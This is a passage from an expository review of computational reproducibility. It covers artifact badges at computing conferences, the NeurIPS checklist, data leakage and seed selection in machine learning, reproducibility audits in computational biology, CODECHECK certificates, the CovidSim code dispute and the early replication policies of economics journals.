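| Not submitted for evaluation | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Available | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Functional | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Results Reproduced | 64% | 27% | 9% |

A reader choosing between two artifacts has good reason to prefer the one with the higher badge. The evidence is weaker for the highest and lowest badges, because only 22 artifacts had the Reproduced badge and 20 the Available badge, compared with 140 that had the Functional badge.

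Individual badges could be misleading. One paper had all three, but the material online produced only supplementary figures. Another had an Available badge, but its link led to an empty repository. A third had only the Functional badge, yet the researchers reproduced all its claims. They suspect that its authors had never applied for the higher badge.

### Reusing 97 artifacts with the top badge

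Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, studied 97 artifacts, all of which had passed the most demanding check. The artifacts came from two conferences, ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS, in 2020 and one recent year. The researchers tested whether they could find each artifact, whether it was complete, whether they could easily get the resources it needed, and whether it ran within an hour.

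About 12% of the artifacts were missing or lacked key components. Of the complete ones, 27% needed resources that may be hard to obtain, and 22% did not run within an hour. Mirkovic and colleagues count the remaining 43 artifacts, 44% of the total, as successfully reused.

The 44% reflects several kinds of failure. About 85 artifacts were complete, and about 62 of those needed only resources that were easy to get. An ordinary researcher could have tried those 62, and roughly 69% of them ran within an hour. This is close to the 64% for Reproduced badges in the table above, although the samples and rules differ. An artifact that needs a rare machine may still be sound, and its evaluators may have had access to such a machine.

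Getting an artifact to run within an hour is also a much less demanding test than adapting its code to a new purpose. The packaging did not help, as 38% of the artifacts combined more than one packaging system, such as a container and a separate Python environment. Every artifact in the sample had the same badge, so the study cannot show whether artifacts without it would have done worse.

### Selection, age and unequal badges

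Badges can predict which artifacts work even if evaluation improves none of them. Suppose 100 papers have artifacts, and 50 of the artifacts run. Researchers submit 45 working artifacts and 15 broken ones for a badge, and the committee rejects the broken ones without asking for repairs. All 45 artifacts with badges then run, but only 5 of the other 55 do. The badge is an excellent guide for readers, but evaluation has not changed the number of working artifacts, which is still 50.

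In this example, authors with good code are more likely to apply, and the committee then removes the failures. Both probably happen at real conferences. Winter and colleagues could not separate the two effects, because their group without badges mixes artifacts that failed evaluation with artifacts that were never submitted. The 2025 security study compared submitted with unsubmitted artifacts, which avoids the effect of the committee's screening but not that of the authors' choice to apply. A team that plans to maintain its software for years has more reason to apply, which could also explain the busier GitHub repositories.

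Committees are fairly recent, so evaluated artifacts tend to be newer and have had less time to break, which further complicates the comparison. At the four smaller security conferences, the share of papers with code also rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share whose code ran rose from 0.8% to 21%. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after a committee was introduced would credit it with the whole trend.

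However, a failure today does not prove that the evaluators made a mistake, because software packages and web data can disappear after the evaluation. FICS's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) describes an award-winning artifact from a study of website cookies. When other researchers tried to reproduce the work, 14.9% of the original web addresses were no longer reachable.

Pooling results across conferences is risky because badge requirements vary. EuroSys, for example, accepts minimal examples for the Functional badge. Requirements can also change within one conference, as when USENIX Security replaced the single "Artifact Evaluated" badge it awarded in 2020 and 2021 with three badges in 2022. The later studies also use different standards. The 2023 security study required results within 5% of the published figure, its follow-up allowed 10%, and the test of 97 artifacts counted those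 that ran within an hour.

The existing studies therefore support using badges as a guide to which artifacts are likely to be available and to run, but they do not isolate the effect of evaluation. Conferences could help measure part of that effect by keeping the version that authors first submit, so that someone could test it years later alongside the version that earned the badge. Both versions would have the same authors and nearly the same age, so any difference would come mainly from repairs during evaluation. The comparison would not measure the effect of the care that authors take before submitting because they know an evaluator will open the files.

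## Code availability and reproducibility checks in machine learning

In a typical machine learning paper, researchers train a model on one part of a dataset, test it on the rest and report a score that beats earlier methods. Machine learning publishes more than most fields, but its conferences check artifacts less formally than those described so far. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) compared conference rules and found that the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had no artifact evaluation committees and awarded no badges. They rely instead on authors' declarations, encouragement to release code, and volunteers who try to reproduce published papers.

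### The NeurIPS 2019 program

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a checklist and a public reproducibility challenge, which Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Under the code policy, the conference expected but did not require code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Authors could wait until the final version to submit their code, so reviewers often had to judge a paper without seeing it.

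Critics of the policy pointed to confidential data, proprietary software and experiments too large for anyone else to run. Some also argued that releasing code spreads its mistakes, whereas writing a new program from the paper's description can expose them. Pineau and colleagues agree that reimplementation is valuable, but argue that a result is much easier to verify with the original code.

On the checklist, authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their algorithm, data and experiments. Almost all (97%) said they had described their method clearly. For 36% of submissions, authors said error bars did not apply to their results, although only 9% listed theory as their main subject.

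Nobody systematically verified these answers, and Pineau and colleagues list their accuracy as an open question. One exception was the claim to have supplied code, which authors made for about 40% of submissions. At least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those. Some of the remaining claims may have been false, or reviewers may have overlooked the files. When reviewers noticed code, they looked at it in 43% of cases (2,255 of 5,298).

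For the challenge, volunteers chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce their main claims, often as a university course project. They signed up for 173 papers. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, gives the total number of accepted papers as 1,427. Reviewers assessed 84 reports and selected a small number for publication in the journal *ReScience*. Pineau and colleagues give no overall success rate because most reports were too nuanced for a single score.

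### Effect on code sharing

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. It is unclear how much the program contributed, because ICML reached 67% in 2019, when it encouraged authors to submit code but did not yet have a checklist.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) covers a longer period, using a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers that mentioned a link to their code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both code and an open dataset rose from 11% to 64%. The study did not test whether the links worked or the code was complete.

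Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that checklists sped up this trend. Code sharing at NeurIPS grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 afterward. Across seven kinds of information at each of the five conferences, growth was faster after the checklist in only 15 of 35 comparisons. Descriptions of hardware were the exception, and at NeurIPS their growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year.

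But this method can miss a sudden improvement. Coakley and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the years before and after each checklist and compared only the slopes. A one-time jump in 2019, like the one Pineau and colleagues measured, could leave both slopes unchanged. Growth also has to slow once most papers include an item, and 91% already used open datasets by 2024. The dates are also uncertain. Coakley and colleagues date ICML's checklist to 2023, but Pineau and colleagues write that ICML had adapted the NeurIPS checklist by 2020. The program may therefore have raised code sharing in 2019 even though it did not speed up later growth.

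### What NeurIPS checks in 2026

The *Main Track Handbook* from NeurIPS (2026) still requires a checklist but only encourages code. Answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and reviewers do not have to read supplementary material, which is where authors usually put their code. AISTATS (2026), a smaller machine learning conference, similarly has authors include a checklist but makes the link to code optional.

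NeurIPS has stricter rules for its Evaluations & Datasets track, which covers benchmarks, datasets and testing tools. The reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) require code if a paper's main contribution is a reusable program. Researchers who submit more analytical papers may withhold code, but they must explain why, and reviewers can recommend rejection if they cannot assess the claims without it.

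| Item | Rule in 2026 | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist, main track | Required | NeurIPS rejects papers without one. Reviewers may use the answers but do not have to verify them. |
| Code, main track | Encouraged | Reviewers may look at it but do not have to. |
| Reusable program, Evaluations & Datasets track | Code required at submission | Reviewers verify that the link works and that the code is executable and documented. |
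| New dataset, Evaluations & Datasets track | Access and a machine-readable description required | Software tests the links and the description's format. Reviewers judge the content. |
| Agreement between code output and published numbers | No artifact evaluation committee | Volunteers may test it after publication. |

In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), NeurIPS made the volunteer reproducibility challenge an official conference track on an experimental basis. A study must first pass peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and NeurIPS welcomes both successful and failed reproductions. Since researchers choose which papers to test, most papers will probably never be checked this way.

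### Attempts to reproduce published results

In the largest early audit, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using the authors' code. Raff argued that a sound and complete paper should contain enough information for someone else to do this. Pineau and colleagues report that the attempt succeeded for 63.5% of the papers. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Help may have made the difference, but authors who knew that their results were sound may also have been more willing to answer.

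Odd Erik Gundersen's group in Norway first estimated reproducibility without running any experiments. Gundersen and Kjensmo put the rate at 26%, based on what 400 papers documented. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) then ran experiments for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped 8 that needed unavailable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced 6 papers fully and 5 partially.

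| Material available | Papers | Fully or partially reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Data only | 15 | 5 (33%) |

The 86% is far above the 20% that Olszewski and colleagues found for machine learning artifacts at security conferences, but the two studies used very different standards. Gundersen and colleagues allowed much more time and accepted different numbers if they led to the same conclusion. They also did not require every experiment to be finished, and they had completed only 1 of 10 experiments for one of the six successes with shared code.

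The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the reproduction rate are wide, at roughly 49% to 97% for papers with code and data and 15% to 58% for papers with data only. Gundersen and colleagues conclude that poorly documented code matters little as long as authors share it, but their data cannot really show this, because they could find most faults in code only when they had the code, and they reproduced nearly all of those papers. Their evidence about data is more useful. In 5 papers the online dataset did not match the description, and in 4 the authors had not explained how they split the data for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers.

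Both audits cover older papers, and code sharing has since become much more common. Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of papers from 2024 are reproducible, a figure they calculated without rerunning any of the papers. They multiplied the share of papers with code and open data (64%) by Gundersen's success rate for such papers (86%), did the same for papers with only open data (27% and 33%), and added the results: 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64. Using the low ends of both success rates' confidence intervals would give about 35%, and using the high ends would give about 78%. The estimate also assumes that success rates from highly cited papers of 2012–2016 apply to typical papers of 2024.

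### Language-model papers in software engineering

Siddiq and colleagues examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used large language models for software engineering. They inspected the papers and their repositories for seven kinds of problem but did not rerun the experiments. Only 85 papers (13.3%) had no problems. The most common problems were restricted access or unclear licenses (35.9%), missing or incomplete code (35.5%), and unspecified versions of software, data or models (32.2%).

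Code problems fell from 44% of papers in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while version problems rose to 41%. The sample also changed, with the later papers coming mainly from three top conferences and the earlier ones from a wider range of venues, including preprints.

Only 63 of the papers (9.8%) had an artifact badge, although the share reached 20% in 2025. In a rough comparison based on the 2025 counts, 21% of the 34 papers with badges had code problems, compared with 34% of the 135 without. Version problems were more common in papers with badges (50%, compared with 39%). Papers with badges therefore tended to have more complete code but not better records of versions. They may have had more version problems partly because a missing version number is easier to notice when there is an artifact to inspect.

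Siddiq and colleagues also write that over 40% of recent artifacts with the Functional badge fail within months. Their method does not support this claim, because they inspected artifacts for weaknesses that might cause failure and did not run them over time.

### How data leakage inflates a score

An exact rerun can reproduce a machine learning result that is wrong because of data leakage. Leakage occurs when the way researchers collect, sample or prepare data creates a false relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome. Often, information from the test data enters the training process, so the test no longer measures how well the model would do on new cases.

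Suppose researchers want to predict which of 20 patients will recover, using 1,000 yes-or-no measurements of each patient. Suppose also that recovery is a coin toss and the measurements are random, so no model can be right more than half the time on new patients. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. They compare each measurement with the outcomes of all 20 patients and keep the one that matches most often. A random measurement matches 10 outcomes on average, but the best of 1,000 will typically match about 17.
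2. They divide the patients into 10 for training and 10 for testing.
3. They train a model, which learns to predict recovery whenever the chosen measurement is "yes".
4. They test the model. Since the measurement matches 17 of the 20 patients, it matches 8.5 of the 10 test patients on average, and the researchers report an accuracy of about 85%.

The mistake is in step 1, where the researchers used the test patients' outcomes to choose the measurement. They should have divided the patients first and chosen the measurement using only the training group.

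| | Measurement chosen from all 20 patients | Measurement chosen from the 10 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in training | About 8.5 of 10 | 9 or 10 of 10 |
| Correct in testing | About 8.5 of 10 | About 5 of 10 |
| Correct on 10 new patients | About 5 | About 5 |

If someone reruns the faulty script on the same data, it will choose the same measurement and return the same inflated score. Dividing the patients differently after step 1 will not help, because the researchers chose the measurement to fit all 20 of them. Testing the model on new patients would reveal the problem, and so would reading the code, where the selection comes before the division. The online guide *Data leakage* gives a code example with the same fault, using 200 samples and 10,000 random measurements. It recommends the pipeline function in scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, because the function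 can restrict the selection step to the training data.

### Fields affected by leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage. Some involve poor separation of training and test data, as in the example above. A model may also use an input that gives away the answer, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. Sometimes the test data do not represent the cases the claim is about. For instance, a study may claim to make predictions for new patients but test the model on different samples from patients whose data were also used in training.

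Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that had together found leakage in 294 papers. In the latest update to their table, from May 2024, they count 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 publications. The table is on Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

These totals depend on which papers someone happened to examine, so they do not show how common leakage is. The rates in individual reviews range from 18 of 122 papers in one review of neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal prediction. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the true total is far higher. Most of the reviewers had read only the papers, so they would have missed errors visible only in the code.

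Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that tested predictions on separate data and had complete code and data available. Four had leakage, and only those four claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and nearly disappeared in the fourth, where the gap in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers alone.

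Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors answer 21 questions to explain why their study is free of leakage. They report that the questions would have exposed all four errors, but they already knew the errors when they tested this. As with the NeurIPS checklist, a reviewer needs the code and data to verify the answers.

### Seeds and weak baselines

Training usually involves random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. The same program can produce a different score with a different seed. Suppose two methods both average 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. If researchers run their own method with five seeds and report the best score, but run the rival method only once, they can expect about 81.2% for their own and 80% for the rival. If they save the winning seed in their code, a rerun in the same environment will return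 their score every time, even though the 1.2-point advantage comes entirely from luck.

Fixing the random seed helps someone repeat a number, but they need to run several seeds to judge whether that number is meaningful. Gundersen and colleagues found four papers whose code did not specify seeds, and still reproduced all four to some extent because they required only that the conclusion be the same.

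A comparison can also be unfair because of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. Researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method but run the older one, the baseline, with default settings. Pineau and colleagues cite studies in which new methods were often no better than existing ones after a more thorough search for good settings. In one, by Melis and colleagues, a properly tuned standard language model from an older family beat more recent designs. Rerunning the code cannot reveal a weak baseline, because the poor settings are part of the code. An auditor has to tune both methods with similar effort, which may take more computing time than the original study.

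### Computing cost and closed models

Even with complete code and data, some experiments are too expensive for reviewers or most other researchers to repeat. Pineau and colleagues give two examples, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT, but note that other groups reproduced both within months. High cost therefore limits independent checks to results that a well-funded group cares about. Smaller studies can also take a long time to check. For 12 of their 22 papers, Gundersen and colleagues used up all 40 hours without completing every experiment.

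Closed language models have made reproducibility checks harder since the early audits. A company may let researchers send questions to a model over the internet without releasing the model's code, training data or weights (the numbers it learned in training). If the company later changes or withdraws the model, the same script may return different answers or fail. Gundersen and colleagues warn that results from such models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently.

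Siddiq and colleagues recommend that authors record the exact model version, the date of access and all settings, and archive their prompts and sample outputs. They also want each study to include at least one open model that others can still run if a company withdraws its closed model. If authors archive every output, an auditor can recalculate the published scores without access to the closed model, but cannot confirm that the model produced those outputs.

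## Rerunning and code review in computational biology

Biologists use computers to search genetic data, simulate cells and forecast epidemics. Much of the evidence on whether others can reproduce their results comes from audits of published papers, as in machine learning.

### Microarray studies

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Researchers process its raw readings in many steps to find which genes differ in activity between, for example, healthy and diseased tissue. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009) examined 18 microarray articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. For each article, two teams of analysts independently tried to regenerate one table or figure. They reproduced 2 of the 18 analyses in principle and 6 partially or with some discrepancies, but could not reproduce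 the other 10.

The main reason for failure was missing data, even though several journals already required authors to deposit such data publicly. Most discrepancies arose because authors had not fully labeled their data or explained how they had processed them. The 10 failures are weak evidence that the analyses were wrong, because no one can tell whether an analysis is sound without the data. Poor records can also make serious errors hard to find, as in the Duke University cancer studies, where outsiders needed what Baggerly (2025) calls "forensic bioinformatics" to infer what the authors had done.

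### Code on request at *Science*

In February 2011 the journal *Science* began requiring authors to supply their data and code to anyone who asked after publication. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (Stodden et al., 2018) tested the policy on a random sample of 204 papers. The researchers obtained artifacts for 44% of the papers and estimated that 26% of the full sample had reproducible findings. So more than half of the papers could not be rerun because their artifacts were not obtained, and about six in ten of the rest were reproducible.

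*Replicability or reproducibility?*, an article on computational neuroscience, describes how Stodden's group requested code and data. Only 24 papers already provided both through links or supplementary files, so the group wrote to request them for the other 180. About 26% of the requests got no reply. Other authors asked why the group wanted the material, made promises they did not keep, or pointed back to the supplementary files.

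The same article also states that the group obtained artifacts for 36% of the papers. This is consistent with the 44% if the 36% refers to the 180 papers whose authors the group contacted. That would be about 65 papers, and adding the 24 that needed no request gives 89, or 44% of 204.

*Science* covers many fields, so these rates are not specific to biology.

### Systems biology models

A systems biology model describes a biological process with equations, often ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which specify how fast each quantity changes. Suppose a cell makes 2 units of a protein per minute and breaks down 1% of its stock per minute. If X is the amount of protein, then dX/dt = 2 − 0.01X, and X levels off at 200, where production and breakdown balance. If a paper misprints 0.01 as 0.001, a reader who simulates the equation will find that X levels off at 2,000. If it misprints the minus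 sign as a plus, X will grow without limit.

Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, found errors of both kinds among 455 published ODE models from 152 journals. They did the audit as part of their work for BioModels, a public database of biological models. Curators wrote 389 of the models in a standard format from the papers' equations. Authors had submitted the other 66 in that format, and the curators checked these against the papers. The curators then simulated each model in different software from the original. A model passed if it matched at least one of its paper's main simulation figures, apart from deviations too small to affect the conclusion.

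| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced directly from the paper | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after curators corrected the model | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Not reproduced | 169 | 37% |

The curators tried to contact authors about 90 models and received replies about 27. They identified likely causes for 99 of the 169 failures. Of these 99 models, 52 lacked parameter values, 44 lacked starting concentrations, and 36 had inconsistent equations, with some having more than one fault. The curators could not tell what was wrong with the other 70.

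This audit mainly tested whether the paper described the model correctly. Researchers may have run correct code, produced a correct figure and then made a mistake when they typed the equations. Rerunning their code would not have revealed this mistake. But in the 70 unexplained cases, the published figure could be wrong.

The sample was not random, because BioModels chose models according to funding, collaborations and curators' interests. Curators were also less likely to select a model that looked irreproducible at first sight, so Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher. The work took about a week per model on average, or nearly nine person-years in total. A later study of the same database, *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (2025), also examines whether different simulation programs give the same results for the same model.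 This could expose results that depend on a quirk of one program.

### Notebooks attached to biomedical papers

A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines code, its output and explanatory text. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) wrote software that searched the PubMed Central archive for papers mentioning Jupyter notebooks, downloaded the notebooks from GitHub, installed their dependencies (the software packages the code needs) and tried to run them. The table shows what happened to the notebooks in the 2023 run.

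| Stage | Notebooks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 | – |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 83% |
| Selected for a rerun | 15,817 | 70% |
| Dependencies installed | 10,388 | 66% |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 | 12% |
| Gave identical output | 879 | 73% |

The largest loss by far came after installation, when 9,100 notebooks stopped with an error. In 6,588 of these (72%), the code could not find or import a package, which suggests that many authors had listed their dependencies incompletely or not at all. Another 1,249 (14%) could not open a file, usually because the repository lacked the data or the code used a file path that existed only on the author's computer.

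Samuel and Mietchen state in their abstract that all 15,817 notebooks came with a standard list of dependencies, but in their results section they count only 11,818 that did. Where there was no list, the software installed a default set of common packages, possibly in different versions from the ones originally used. This may explain why some notebooks ran but gave different output. Only 1 of the 324 notebooks with different output had a list, compared with at least 353 of the 879 with identical output.

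The 879 successes are 5.6% of the notebooks selected for a rerun, close to the 5.9% in a smaller run in 2021. The rate is low partly because nobody repaired the notebooks, though Samuel and Mietchen note that many of the faults are easy to fix by hand. Their software also ignored containers, even when authors had supplied them. The 5.6% is therefore an estimate of how often notebooks rerun successfully without manual repair, and a patient researcher would probably do better. However, an earlier group examined 22 notebooks from five biomedical papers in detail and tried some repairs, but reproduced only 3.

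The percentages also describe notebooks rather than papers. About 76% of the notebooks came from repositories with ten or more notebooks, so a few large projects could considerably affect the results.

This rate is hard to compare with the 63% of systems biology models that Tiwari and colleagues eventually reproduced, because much more effort went into each model. The notebook run took 43 days, including interruptions, or about four minutes per notebook. Tiwari's curators spent about a week on each model, corrected mistakes and wrote to authors, and they counted a model as reproduced if just one figure matched.

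### What a CODECHECK certificate covers

Many of these faults would have come to light if someone other than the authors had tried the code before publication. Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen founded CODECHECK to arrange such trials, and describe it in *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021). A check goes as follows:

1. The authors send the journal their code, data and instructions along with the manuscript.
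2. The journal finds a codechecker, who follows the instructions and tries to regenerate some or all of the results.
3. If something fails, the codechecker reports it and waits for the authors to fix it. They repeat this until the code works or the codechecker concludes that it cannot.
4. The codechecker writes a certificate that explains how the code ran and includes copies of the regenerated figures and tables.
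5. The codechecker deposits the certificate in a public archive, with the code and data unless there are restrictions.
6. The journal can pass the certificate to the paper's reviewers or link to it from the published article.

The code must run and produce the output files that the authors promised, but the regenerated results do not have to be identical to the published ones. The codechecker can comment on any visible differences. The badge reads only "code works", so a reader who wants to know how well the numbers matched must read the certificate.

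Nüst and Eglen stress that a codechecker does not review the code. They call their test a "low bar" and concede that authors could cheat. The script with duplicated rows from the earlier example would still get a certificate. They expect the published code and data to let other people look for errors later, and they think full code review would take even more resources.

A CODECHECK check generally takes one person two to five hours, including writing the certificate but not computing time, which was sometimes days. Nüst and Eglen consider this similar to the time an ordinary peer review takes. Those hours are well below the 13 per artifact that SC21 reviewers reported, and CODECHECK normally needs only one person per paper.

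By December 2020 the project had issued 25 certificates. According to its register, six were demonstrations, five covered Covid-19 models, and six came from a conference on geographic information. Only seven involved a journal or publisher. All 25 checks succeeded, but several were on code that project members had written. Nüst and Eglen recommend reporting failed checks only to a paper's authors, to avoid discouraging people from sharing code, but then the public register could never show how often papers fail.

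### Journals that make code available to reviewers

Some journals ask authors to provide code during peer review so that reviewers can read it. *Recommendations for open data science* (2016) reports that *GigaScience* already treated ease of reproducibility as a key review criterion. *From policy to practice* (2025), a survey of ecology and evolution journals, quotes a policy that requires authors to supply "novel code" privately for peer review. The survey warns that authors may not know what counts as novel, and advises journals to define such terms.

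*PLOS Biology* made code sharing mandatory at the start of 2026, after three years of requesting it for all accepted articles. *Formalizing our commitment to code sharing* (Pariente and Cadwallader, 2026) explains that the rule covers all code that authors wrote to produce their findings, including short scripts that clean data or draw figures. Editors and reviewers should have access to the code from submission onward, and it must be public by the time the article appears. But the journal does not require reviewers to run or read it. Pariente and Cadwallader write that peer review will not change, and that reviewers are likely to assess code when it is crucial to the manuscript.

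*PLOS Medicine* is introducing a similar policy during 2026 and will make it mandatory in 2027. *Requiring code sharing to strengthen transparency and trust in research* (Lumbard, Cadwallader and Soper, 2026) reports that 53% of the journal's 2025 articles shared code. Here too, reviewers may ask to see the code, especially if it is central to the study's claims.

These policies could make much more code available without increasing code review. Neither PLOS editorial reports how many reviewers open the code or how long they spend on it. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers often did not look at code even when they had noticed it. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026), an audit that also rates journal policies, sensibly scores reviewers' access to code separately from public availability. If a journal collects code only after acceptance, reviewers cannot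 check it for errors before the paper is accepted.

Requesting material before review can have a large effect. Nüst and Eglen cite an editor, Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, who asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts before sending them to reviewers. Researchers withdrew 21 of the manuscripts, and 19 of the remaining 20 failed peer review. Some of those who withdrew may have had no usable data, while others may have found it easier to submit elsewhere.

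### The CovidSim dispute

On 16 March 2020 a group at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, a set of forecasts for the Covid-19 epidemic. The program behind it, CovidSim, simulates individual people who infect each other at home, school, university and work. Its results suggested that up to half a million people could die in the UK if the government took no measures. The University of Cambridge notes that commentators have called this forecast one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. The Imperial group did not immediately release the code, and the version it later published had been reworked.

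On 6 May a software engineer using the pseudonym Sue Denim published a hostile assessment, *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020). It charged mainly that the program could give very different results when run twice with the same settings and random seeds, although two such runs should agree exactly. According to Communications of the ACM, critics also objected that the programmers had buried assumptions in the code, where outsiders could not easily find or question them.

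The charge about seeds had some basis. *Corona virus* (2020), a forum thread that reposts a press report, quotes researchers in Edinburgh who compared two runs with the same settings. The first run created a file describing the simulated network, and the second reused that file. The results were "quite different". The developers supplied a fix, but also replied that the model was stochastic, meaning it involves chance.

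In a newsgroup discussion, Holsti explained that the program used its random numbers differently depending on how it stored its data, so the two runs followed different random sequences. This was a bug, but its effect was much like choosing another seed. It would make single runs differ without necessarily changing the average of many runs. It also made the program harder to test, because a programmer who changed something could not easily tell whether a new result came from the change or from chance.

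John Carmack, a well-known video game developer who helped clean up the code, had a better opinion of it. He said that it did better under automated analysis than a lot of newer code, and that the bugs he found were mostly in unused parts of the program. His comments appear in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, so they come from a contributor to the code and were published by the institution under criticism.

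Eglen then carried out a check at Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics by rerunning all the simulations on a high-performance computer. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate on 29 May. Eglen's output files were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the reworked code. The numbers differed slightly from those in the March report, mostly by less than 5%. Imperial College London gives three reasons: the program now returned the same output for the same seeds, the population files had changed slightly, and each new figure was an average of ten runs instead of the result of one.

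The check therefore showed that the reworked program supported the report's main findings, but it did not test the code that the group had used in March. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) later ran that original version in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*. They reproduced Report 9 exactly on the Azure cloud service but could not get the same results on a Linux machine.

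### Whether the forecasts were right

Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and neither the bugs nor the successful reruns could show whether the forecasts were right. Bugs can have effects too small to spoil a forecast, and even a program without bugs will make a bad one if its assumptions about the disease are wrong.

Edeling and colleagues tested how much CovidSim's predictions depended on its inputs. The program had 940 parameters, many of which had no role in simulating Covid-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers narrowed them down to 19 that strongly affected the results. They then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, varying the 19 parameters within plausible ranges.

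They measured how much the program magnified uncertainty using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The average coefficient for the predicted deaths was about 3 times the average for the inputs in one scenario and about 2 times in the other. So if the inputs typically varied by 10% of their means, the predicted deaths would vary by about 30% in the first scenario and 20% in the second.

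The ratio of 3 came from a scenario with strict controls, for which Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths. The average prediction across the new runs was almost twice as high, and the range included unlikely outcomes five or six times as high. The predictions were still clearly below the number of deaths that the UK recorded. The second scenario, with looser controls and faster spread, came closer but did not fit the data well. However, Edeling and colleagues point out that Report 9 never claimed its settings would match deaths in the following months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once.

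R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, was an especially important input. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* also reproduced the March forecasts, and found that CovidSim would have predicted later events well with a higher initial R0. This suggests that at least part of the error came from an input, which neither a code review nor a rerun with the same settings would have corrected.

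Researchers in Edinburgh also used CovidSim for a study in the *BMJ*. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* reports their finding that, without effective vaccination, none of the proposed mitigation strategies would have brought predicted UK deaths below 200,000. But that finding came from CovidSim, so it cannot independently confirm the model's assumptions. The forecast of half a million deaths is even harder to test because it assumed the UK would take no measures, and the UK went into lockdown.

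## The American Economic Association's data editor

The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes eight journals, including the *American Economic Review*, one of the five most prestigious in economics. Since 2019, the AEA's data editor has checked replication packages before the journals publish the papers. Economics was slow to adopt such checks. At first, anyone who doubted a result had to ask the authors for their data. Journals then set up archives, and some later began to test what authors deposited.

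### From requests to archives

Ragnar Frisch, the founding editor of *Econometrica*, promised in 1933 that the journal would normally publish the raw data behind its articles. Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon (2022) recount in *The Economics of Research Reproducibility* that the journal later abandoned this rule. In the 1980s, Dewald, Thursby and Anderson asked authors published in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* for their data and programs and tried to reproduce their results. They concluded in 1986 that inadvertent errors in published articles were common.

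The same journal became one of the first to require authors to deposit their material. McCullough and colleagues (2006) tested the archive using 193 empirical papers published between 1996 and 2003. Only 69 had both data and code available. The group reproduced 14, or 7% of all the papers and 20% of those with data and code.

The *American Economic Review* introduced its data and code policy in 2004. In an audit of 39 of its articles, 20 had suitable data and code in the archive and another 11 used proprietary data, so the auditors reported 80% compliance. But they checked only nine papers' results and fully reproduced the results of five.

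Chang and Li (2017) tried to reproduce 67 articles from leading economics journals and succeeded with one-third using only the journals' archives. The rate rose to about half when they got help from authors and excluded papers whose data or software they could not get. Colliard and colleagues also cite a 38% success rate for one of the AEA's own journals, *AEJ: Applied Economics*, between 2009 and 2018. Another test, of 203 papers without restricted data from nine journals, had a success rate of only 14%, but it was stricter because researchers had to reproduce the final tables from the raw data.

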